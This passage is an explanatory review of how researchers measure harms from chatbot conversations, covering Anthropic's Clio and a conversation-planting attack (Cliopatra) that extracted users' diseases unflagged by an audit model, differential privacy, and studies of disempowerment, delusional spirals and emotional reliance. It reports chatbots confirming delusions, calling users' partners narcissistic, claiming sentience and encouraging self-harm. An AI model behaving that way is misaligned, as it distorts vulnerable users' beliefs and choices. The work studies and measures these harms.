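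Clio also hides rare events. Suppose 12 conversations in a sample of 250,000 describe a hospital stay after bad advice. If the minimum cluster size is 50, they can't form their own cluster, so Clio either drops them or groups them with something more common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but serious events and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum sizes for privacy reasons, which will hide more of these events.

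The transcript also doesn't establish what the user intended. A person who asks how many tablets are dangerous may be a worried parent, a novelist or someone planning to take them. Clio also can't track what happens after the conversation, a limit that Tamkin and colleagues call fundamental. The bookkeeper's hospital stay is in the log only because she came back and mentioned it, which most people in her position would have no reason to do.

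Even the measured frequency of a topic depends on how analysts draw the sample. Anthropic has sampled conversations at random, and has also sampled Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations they came from. The second method favours long conversations. If one conversation in 100 contains fifty replies and the other 99 contain five each, the long ones make up 1% of the first kind of sample but about 9% of the second. The choice of method could therefore change the apparent frequency of a harm about ninefold if the harm occurs mainly in long conversations.

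Anthropic advises outside researchers not to use open-ended clusters to measure how common harms are. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. The instructions for naming clusters also favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a correct answer without caveats may end up under "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and about 10% of conversations cover several topics but go into only one cluster. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring frequencies, and most published estimates of harmful conversations use them.

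### An attack on the privacy layers

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested what an attacker could learn from Clio's output. The researchers built a local copy of Clio, filled it with real conversations from a public dataset and added 100 invented medical ones. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the target's disease. The attacker planted conversations in the system, which caused the disease to appear in its published cluster descriptions.

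The results varied with the models that ran the system. A cautious version of the attack guessed only when it found clear evidence. In samples of 1,000 conversations, it extracted the disease of 65% of the targets when one family of models ran the system, and 17% when Claude models did. Every guess it made with the Claude models was correct. In a further test across four families of models, the attack succeeded on 163 clusters, and the model that performed Clio's final audit flagged none of them.

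The attack becomes much harder as the sample grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the success rate fell from 26% in samples of 1,000 to 8% in samples of 10,000 and 2% in samples of 100,000. Anthropic's own studies usually use even larger samples. The company judged this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, since it publishes a sample's dates only after the study and staff check every cluster before release. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published clusters. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

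Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't include an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance. The two tests are compatible, since outsiders working only from the published clusters identified no one, while an attacker who can also plant conversations sometimes succeeds, at least in small samples. Planted conversations could also make a problem look more common in a study of harm than it is.

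### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers the formal guarantee that Clio lacks. It requires that the published results would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. Write x and x′ for two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, M for the randomized procedure that produces the results, and E for any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

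Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A small ε gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1, including the bookkeeper's conversation makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Someone who reads the results can therefore learn very little about her conversation, whatever else they know about her.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google Research. The system embeds conversations much as Clio does but finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means. It then adds random noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a threshold. In the remaining clusters, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the cluster's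 summary from these keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never sees a conversation, so it can't leak the bakery's name, and the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a language model following its instructions. Each stage that uses the data adds to the privacy loss, ε, and the total is the sum of the values for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts.

This protection makes harm harder to measure. Noise that is negligible in a cluster of 5,000 conversations can swamp a count of three. An empty cluster can pass the threshold by chance. Urania then gives it random keywords, so a published topic may be one that nobody discussed. If "bleeding" isn't on the list of keywords, no summary will include it as a keyword, however many users mention it. The guarantee applies to single conversations rather than to users, so someone who talks to a chatbot every day gets weaker protection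 than someone who uses it once. Heavy users are often the people researchers most want to study.

How much quality Urania loses depends on how quality is measured. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that applies Urania to requests for images, reports that evaluators preferred its summaries to non-private ones. Annamalai and colleagues note that Urania covers fewer topics. Both can be true, since a summary can be easy to read even when the results omit whole subjects.

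Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models and ε = 25, 48% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, compared with 100% against Clio. They chose this very high ε for comparison and say it would probably be inadequate in practice. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both *Cliopatra* and *Urania*, so this comparison doesn't come from a neutral party.

Later work has produced other methods, and *SHIP* (2026) considers five with strict guarantees. It points out that most existing work publishes each attribute separately. Such a report could give the number of very long conversations and the number with signs of distress, but not the number with both.

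### Log analysis at other companies and by outsiders

OpenAI used fixed categories for its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, a tool first removed personal details, then five classifiers labelled the conversations, each choosing from up to 333 labels. OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users. Microsoft's analysis of health conversations with its Copilot chatbot is closer to Clio, because a model produced the summaries and clusters. Google's ATLAS also removes personal details and summarizes conversations to assign them to categories.

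Fixed labels make counts easier to compare from month to month, but like a written policy, they miss any problem that isn't on the list. Clustering conversations without preset labels can reveal a new problem, which a classifier can then count.

Until 2026, the companies chose which questions to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but received only clusters and counts, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that the company disliked.

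The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. This helps show people's exposure to harm, because bad advice on a contract can do more damage than a bad poem. The Oxford group's early results link users' feelings to Claude's behaviour. For example, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. Claude labelled both the feelings and the behaviour from the same conversations, so some of the link may come from how it reads them.

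Outside researchers also had trouble checking their questions because they couldn't read the Claude conversations. They tried the questions out on a public dataset instead, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had caused errors.

None of these studies followed people after the conversation. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude use. This could connect patterns of use with what people say happened to them, but only for those who agree to an interview.

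### Public and donated conversations

Researchers who want to read whole conversations can use public datasets. The best known is WildChat, which contains a million conversations from a public website that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size and comes from a site where visitors compare models. With these datasets, anyone can check another researcher's labels against the text, which is impossible with Clio's output.

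The people in these datasets aren't typical users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both, they found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS users more often tested what the models would do. One large LMSYS cluster consisted of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content, so a harm rate from LMSYS would partly reflect people trying to provoke the model. People with something private to discuss also have good reason to avoid a site that publishes conversations, and WildChat's maintainers have since removed several sensitive conversations. Both datasets record conversations with older models, so they can't show how people use current ones.

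Donated logs come from ordinary use of the real product. Many chatbots let users download their history, and researchers can ask users to donate it. Donors can also fill in questionnaires or share medical information, which lets researchers link conversations to outcomes. Public datasets rarely allow this. In the bookkeeper's case, a researcher could compare her hospital record with the reply about ibuprofen.

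Donated logs can misstate how common harm is, because harmed users may be more or less likely than others to donate. Suppose one user in 1,000 has been harmed, and harmed users are 20 times as likely as others to donate. About 2% of donors will then have been harmed, which is about 20 times the true rate. Shame could instead make the estimate too low, especially if donors can delete conversations before they share the file. Researchers who recruit through a support group for harmed users can study how those conversations developed, but can't estimate how often such cases occur. People who have died can't donate, although their families sometimes can.

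European law provides two other ways to get logs. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, so donors can request their logs even if the service has no download button. Researchers would still depend on volunteers, so the same biases would remain. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers studying certain serious risks in the EU can apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, for a company's data. If the regulator approves them, it sends the company a request for access. This could avoid the bias from relying on volunteers, but it applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers would still need to link the logs to other records to learn what happened to the users.

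## Estimating how often conversations show signs of harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied classifiers with fixed categories to about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It counted conversations that could harm the user, then looked for signs that the harm occurred. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the team used Clio.

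### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues study what they call situational disempowerment, which occurs when a person has false beliefs about their situation, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

Suppose a woman suspects that her sister has taken money from their mother's account. Reality distortion occurs if she shows Claude a bank statement with one ordinary transfer on it and Claude tells her that it proves the theft. Value judgement distortion occurs if she asks whether her sister is a bad person, Claude calls the sister toxic, and she accepts that judgement without asking herself how much the money matters to her. Action distortion occurs if she asks Claude for a message that cuts off all contact and sends it word for word, although she cares a lot about keeping the family together.

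That case is invented, but model-written summaries of the real conversations describe similar ones. In some, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user, with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called users' partners "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

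A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, a form of harm potential. They treated actual disempowerment as a separate and harder question.

### From 1.5 million conversations to 720

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations irrelevant to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results exclude harm that users deliberately did to others with Claude's help. This filtering left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.

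A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild potential for reality distortion, while confirming a delusion counts as severe. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a crisis in the user's life. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had occurred.

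Opus found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability.

The rates varied greatly by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If many programmers switched to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even though nothing had changed for the remaining users.

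Opus found markers of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), or about 720. It found markers of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270, and no markers of actual value judgement distortion.

For actions, a typical marker is a user who reports sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". For beliefs, the marker can be a statement such as "you've opened my eyes", or a step the user took because of the belief, such as ending a relationship. The summaries mention financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Most users with distorted beliefs showed no regret and kept their beliefs. The 0.048% therefore includes both people who suffered realized harm, such as losing money or a partner, and people who may only have accepted a false claim.

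Among conversations with at least moderate potential, markers were more common when the amplifying factors were stronger, especially attachment and treating Claude as an authority. This could help a developer decide which conversations to watch. But Opus rated both the markers and the factors from the same text, which may account for some of the correlation.

### How Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings

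One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Sharma and colleagues compared these 350 ratings with Opus's. Opus gave the same rating as the human 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A judge that called every conversation "mild" would pass it except when the human rating was "severe". Confusing "moderate" with "severe" also counts as agreement in the 96%, but it changes the 0.076% figure.

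Sharma and colleagues tested the screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It kept almost 90% of the ones that Opus rated moderate or severe on any scale. The screen kept about 22% of all 5,000 conversations but only 7% of the main sample, so the two sets are quite different, and it may have missed a larger or smaller share of harmful cases in ordinary traffic.

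The classifiers for detecting markers had the weakest check. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of positive examples. They argue that if a classifier often gave false positives, they would have seen many when they searched the larger dataset for those examples. This is a fair reason to think the classifiers were not badly wrong, but with rates this low, even a small error could noticeably change the estimates.

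### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Sharma and colleagues say that their figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, since users may never return to report what happened. They also analysed each conversation separately, so if the woman in the example starts a new conversation to say that she has lost her sister, their analysis would not connect it to the message that Claude wrote.

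This argument covers only the cases the method misses, but the method can also count cases that aren't real. For example, the sister may have taken the money, in which case Claude confirmed a true belief. Opus has only the woman's account. Opus may also mistake a line from a role-play for a statement about the user's life.

Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. The observed rate is made up of correct flags and mistaken ones:

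observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Nobody has measured either error rate for the markers, so this example uses invented ones. If the judge's sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 0.02%, the true rate is (0.00048 − 0.0002) / (0.8 − 0.0002), or about 0.035%, which is about 525 cases in 1.5 million conversations. The judge correctly flags 420 of them, misses 105 and wrongly flags 300 other conversations, for a total of 720 flags. The published figure of 0.048% is too high in this example because there are more false alarms than missed cases.

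The table applies the formula to the observed 0.048% with other invented error rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 1.5 million conversations | True rate if sensitivity is 80% | True rate if sensitivity is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.060% | 0.120% |
| 0.01% | 150 | 0.048% | 0.095% |
| 0.02% | 300 | 0.035% | 0.070% |
| 0.04% | 600 | 0.010% | 0.020% |
| 0.05% | 750 | none: false alarms exceed all flags | none: false alarms exceed all flags |

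The published rate is a lower bound only if the judge misses at least as many cases as it wrongly flags. At a sensitivity of 80%, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.01% or less. The confidence interval reflects only sampling error, so it would be just as narrow if half of the flags were wrong.

An overall false-positive rate of 0.02% doesn't require a very accurate judge, because the screening and severity ratings remove most conversations before the judge looks for markers. Sharma and colleagues analysed clusters drawn from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. If about that many reached the last step, a judge that was wrong on 4% of them would produce about 300 false alarms, and one that was wrong on 10% would produce roughly all 720 flags.

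People could measure the false alarms by reading a few hundred flagged conversations that weren't used to adjust the prompts. Measuring the misses is much harder, because with the 105 missed cases in the example, someone would have to read about 14,000 random unflagged conversations to find one.

The formula also corrects only for markers that are in the text. It can't detect regret that users never typed or estimate what would have happened without Claude. The woman might have sent her sister an angrier message without Claude. Sharma and colleagues found that users commonly sought out the distorted beliefs and built on them, and some probably held those beliefs before the chat. So even with a perfect judge, 0.048% would not be a lower bound on the harm that Claude caused.

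### Measured errors in the logs of harmed users

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, measured how often their judge was wrong. They studied the chat logs of 19 people, chosen because they or their relatives said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had told their stories to the press. One had died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

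The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues read samples of them and defined 28 codes, such as "the user expresses isolation" or "the chatbot claims to have feelings". A Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to its sender. A message matched a code if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the more sensitive codes. By this method, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages.

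To test the judge, three people labelled each message in a sample. On 280 randomly drawn messages, the people found 25 matches and the judge found 49, almost twice as many. Only 19 matches were found by both, so the judge's sensitivity was 76% (19 of 25) and its false-positive rate was 11.8% (30 of 255).

If the same error rates applied to delusional thinking, the formula would reduce the 15.5% to about 6%. This is only an illustration, because the error rates are averages over all 28 codes. For delusional thinking alone, people checked 20 messages, half of them chosen because the judge had flagged them.

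Moore and colleagues checked the most serious messages more carefully. Two of them read every message that the judge had flagged as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts, and they confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. This removed the false positives, but checking only flagged messages can't show how many the judge missed, a limitation that Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge in their own tests on outside data.

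Moore and colleagues report that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the suicidal messages. In the validation sample, however, people agreed with only 3 of the judge's 10 flags for facilitating self-harm. Flags that follow a suicidal message may be more reliable, but nobody has checked. People also agreed with only 3 of 10 flags for violence, and the paper gives two different rates at which chatbots encouraged it, 33.3% and 17%.

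Moore and colleagues recruited harmed users and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so none of these percentages measures how common harm is among chatbot users. The study also has no comparison group. Chatbots may also claim to be sentient in a fifth of their messages to people who talk to them just as much and come to no harm. Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to these participants and can't distinguish delusional conversations from others.

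### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In the October 2025 post that reported its compliance scores, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the three figures can't be added up.

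Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week. Of 800 million people, 0.07% is 560,000 and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially. It also explains that a detector can't find most of the true cases without raising some false alarms. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a population of a million, a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy would flag about 99 sick people and almost 10,000 healthy ones. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so readers can't correct the estimates for those errors.

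The estimates also describe the user's state, not the chatbot's effect on it. Someone who is planning suicide may have been doing so before opening ChatGPT, and may leave the conversation safer, worse off or unchanged. A rise in the 0.15% figure could mean that ChatGPT was making people suicidal, or that suicidal people had begun to trust it more.

### Users, conversations and messages

The published rates look similar enough to invite comparison, but their units differ.

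| Source | What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations with Claude | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Markers of actual reality distortion | Conversations with Claude | 0.048% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT messages | 0.01% |
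| Moore and colleagues | Delusional thinking | Messages from 19 harmed users | 15.5% |

The measured rate of distress depends on whether a company counts users, conversations or messages. A hypothetical service has 100,000 users, who each hold ten conversations a week, with ten messages in each. In one week, 100 users show some sign of distress, each in two conversations and in three messages per conversation. The rate is 0.1% per user (100 of 100,000), 0.02% per conversation (200 of a million) and 0.006% per message (600 of ten million). The company could truthfully publish any of these rates, though the largest is about 17 times the smallest.

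Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the cases are spread over users. If the same 200 conversations came from 200 different people, the rate per user would double while the other two stayed the same. OpenAI published both kinds of rate for psychosis and mania. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message, so the average flagged user sends about a seventh as many flagged messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. For example, if the average user sent 35 messages a week, the average flagged user would send five flagged ones. This calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's figure for users covers only explicit indicators while its figure for messages (0.05%) also includes implicit ones.

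The share of users who show signs of harm also depends on the period measured. If about 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the yearly rate could be anywhere from about 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to about 3.6%, if they are different people each week. A rate per conversation or per message doesn't grow in this way over a longer period.

A few heavy users can dominate a rate per message. In the study by Moore and colleagues, one of the 19 participants accounts for 31% of the messages, while the five with the shortest logs together account for less than 1%. Any percentage of the pooled messages therefore mostly reflects a few participants.

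The rates for Claude and ChatGPT would measure different things even if they used the same unit. OpenAI's 0.07% includes a man in a manic episode even if ChatGPT gives him a careful, sensible reply. If Claude gave him the same reply, his conversation would not count towards the 0.076% with severe reality distortion potential, because Claude would not have confirmed a false belief. It might instead count as severe vulnerability, which Sharma and colleagues found about four times as often.

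### High ratings for risky conversations

Companies also collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which take much less work to gather. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 to study trends and what users liked.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The overall rise was gradual, though, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. The people who give ratings may have changed. If a model makes fewer programming mistakes, fewer programmers complain, and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. But the rate also rose within the high-risk topics, so a shift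 between topics can't explain all of the increase. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. When distortion had actually occurred, the ratings depended on whether users recognized it. Conversations with markers of actual reality distortion were also rated above average, while those with markers of actual action distortion were rated well below. The woman who believes that Claude has exposed her sister as a thief is grateful, but she may give a thumbs-down if she later says she regrets the message she sent.

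User satisfaction is a poor measure of welfare when a model affects what people believe, because a user who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. A company that chose between two versions of a model by ratings alone could pick the one that more often tells people what they already suspect.

Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people may simply like long personal conversations. They checked whether the topic explained the result and found the same pattern across topics. They also accept that some users may want to hand over decisions, even after thinking about it.

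Ratings can also influence how a model behaves, because developers often train models with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and had the preference model choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so it neither steered Claude away from such replies nor favoured them in the way the thumbs-up data might have suggested.

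## Studies of emotional reliance on chatbots

A conversation log may show that a man talks to a chatbot every night, but it usually doesn't show whether he has stopped seeing his friends. To find out, researchers ask users about their lives, once or repeatedly, and sometimes assign them a particular chatbot. Most results in this field are averages of questionnaire answers, so their meaning depends on which questions the researchers asked.

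### Turning reliance into a score

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the four questionnaires from a ChatGPT trial that MIT and OpenAI ran together.

| What it measures | Questionnaire | Answers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1 (never) to 4 (often) | "I lack companionship" |
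| Socialization | LSNS-6, the Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0 (nobody) to 5 (nine or more people) | How many friends the person could call on for help |
| Emotional dependence | Five "craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" |

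A participant's score is the average of their answers, after reversing items such as "I am an outgoing person", where agreement suggests less loneliness. Suppose a man answers 1 to four of the five dependence items and 4 to the other, which is about always needing the chatbot to be available. His score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 1.6, which is above the trial's average of 1.45 after one week. Most participants disagreed with nearly every item.

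The socialization scale covers less than its name may suggest. Only two of its six items concern contact in the past week, and a text message counts as contact. The other four count the relatives and friends a person feels close to. Someone who cancelled every dinner for a month but kept texting could get the same score as before. Fang and colleagues adapted the dependence items from a scale about relationships between people, replacing the person with a chatbot. One item describes feeling empty when the chatbot "distances itself", which makes sense for a partner but is hard to answer about ChatGPT.

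Self-report also depends on honesty and self-knowledge. One item on problematic use asks whether participants have deceived family, friends or therapists about how much they use the chatbot, and people who have done so may deceive researchers too. Others may not notice that they depend on a chatbot until they lose access to it. Someone in a serious crisis may stop answering surveys.

### Joining surveys to ChatGPT logs

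OpenAI can compare what its users say about themselves with what they type. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on conversations and surveyed users about how they saw ChatGPT. They report over 4 million conversations and over 4,000 users in OpenAI's edition of the paper, but over 3 million conversations in another edition. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, describes about 3 million voice conversations by 6,000 heavy users over three months, and a survey of 4,076 of those users.

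The classifiers are LLM judges that look for five broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, and 20 more specific signs, such as pet names. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, so the researchers checked the classifiers against the survey answers. This check is weak because someone can think of ChatGPT as a friend without ever writing anything affectionate to it, and survey answers don't show which messages a classifier mislabeled.

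OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary written with MIT, reports that the vast majority of conversations contained no signs of emotional engagement. The study counted people as heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version, if they were among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice-mode messages on at least one day of the study. Even among these heavy users, only a small group often had emotional conversations, and that group was more likely than the rest to call ChatGPT a friend. Phang and colleagues also link unusually heavy use, such as that of the top tenth of users, to markers of emotional dependence and less perceived contact with other people.

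Harm concentrated in a few users is easy to miss. If one user in 100 rises by two points on a five-point dependence scale and nobody else changes, the average rises by 0.02 points. A trial with 1,000 people would include about ten such users, too few to study separately. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find thousands of such people, but it would still have to establish whether ChatGPT made them dependent.

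### What chance decided in the four-week trial

The project's other half was a randomized trial with 981 participants. Fang and colleagues recruited American adults online, paid them $100 and asked them to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The study randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which differed in how they talked to the chatbot and what they talked about. Some participants typed, some spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, and some spoke to one with an engaging voice that was instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. Within each of these conditions, one group chose their own topics, one received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and one received an impersonal prompt each day, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive. The study did not randomly assign how long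 participants talked.

Fang and colleagues analysed the scores in two ways and got different results for the randomly assigned conditions. The table shows the results for emotional dependence, in points on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Comparison | Decided by chance? | Analysis of all weekly scores | Analysis of final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | Yes | −0.02, not significant | −0.07, significant |
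| Engaging voice against text | Yes | −0.05, not significant | −0.11, significant |
| Impersonal against free topics | Yes | −0.01, not significant | 0.02, not significant |
| Personal against free topics | Yes | −0.02, not significant | −0.06, significant |
| More minutes a day (per standard deviation) | No | 0.03, significant | 0.11, significant |

Both analyses have problems. The analysis of final scores should have one row of data per person, or 981 rows, but the published table lists 4,896 degrees of freedom (the number of rows minus the number of quantities estimated). That fits 4,905 rows, or exactly five per person. If the software counted each person five times, the published standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. With standard errors larger by that factor, the neutral voice and personal topics no longer have a statistically significant effect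 on dependence, while the engaging voice and minutes of use still do. The analysis of weekly scores appears to include each person's starting score among the outcomes, which pulls the estimates towards zero because no condition can change that score.

The result for the engaging voice has a further problem, because both analyses compare people who used the chatbot for the same number of minutes, and the voice itself affected how long people used it. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.35. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, but is compared with a typical user of the engaging voice. Matching people on minutes thus reintroduces differences between the groups that random assignment should have prevented.

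Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, 981 (39%) completed it. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages per session or returned surveys late. If the text and voice versions caused different kinds of people to leave, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

A test of the chatbot's outputs might have ranked the three versions differently than the questionnaires did. LLM judges found empathy in 47% of text replies, 43% of engaging-voice replies and 29% of neutral-voice replies. They judged that the chatbot ignored the user's boundaries in 14% of engaging-voice replies and 3% of text replies. Text looks best by those measures, but people who typed ended with slightly higher dependence scores than people who used the engaging voice, at least in the analysis of final scores.

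### Heavy use and reverse causation

The trial's most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier (β = 0.03) and more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.10, rounded to 0.11 in the table). Here β is the difference in points between people who started with the same score but whose daily use differed by one standard deviation. Across the eight loneliness items, 0.03 points equals about a quarter of a step on one item, as if one person in four had changed a single answer from "rarely" to "sometimes". For dependence, the difference is about half a step on one of the five items.

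Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so these figures are correlations. Suppose a woman's partner moves out in the second week. By the fourth week she is lonelier and talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night instead of five. The analysis adjusts for loneliness at the start of the study, but hers began later. It therefore links her extra minutes to her loneliness, although the loneliness came first and the conversations may have made the month easier.

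A link between chatbot use and loneliness could reflect reverse causation, in which loneliness leads people to use chatbots more. Researchers can check for this by measuring both several times. If extra use in one week predicts loneliness in the next, but loneliness doesn't predict extra use, reverse causation becomes less likely. An event such as a break-up could still affect both. A trial could determine whether use causes loneliness by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

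The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week across all groups, and so did socialization. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Researchers can therefore use the trial to compare versions of ChatGPT, but not to estimate what would have happened without it.

The study also included little heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. The results can't be extended to people who spend several hours a day with a chatbot, who are the main concern in public debate.

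### A companion chatbot against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or, in the comparison group, playing word games. Participants completed four surveys with a 20-item loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health, which includes belonging to a community.

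Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships over three weeks. This makes a large average effect over that period unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for earlier scores would lower that threshold somewhat.

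Guingrich and Graziano also report that people who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more human, and that those people said it had affected their social lives more. Participants rated the effect from harmful to helpful, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the neutral midpoint, so a person who said that Replika had greatly improved her friendships got the same score as one who said that it had badly damaged them. The researchers didn't randomly assign how human participants thought Replika was, so this part of the study is a correlation.

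### Changing how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

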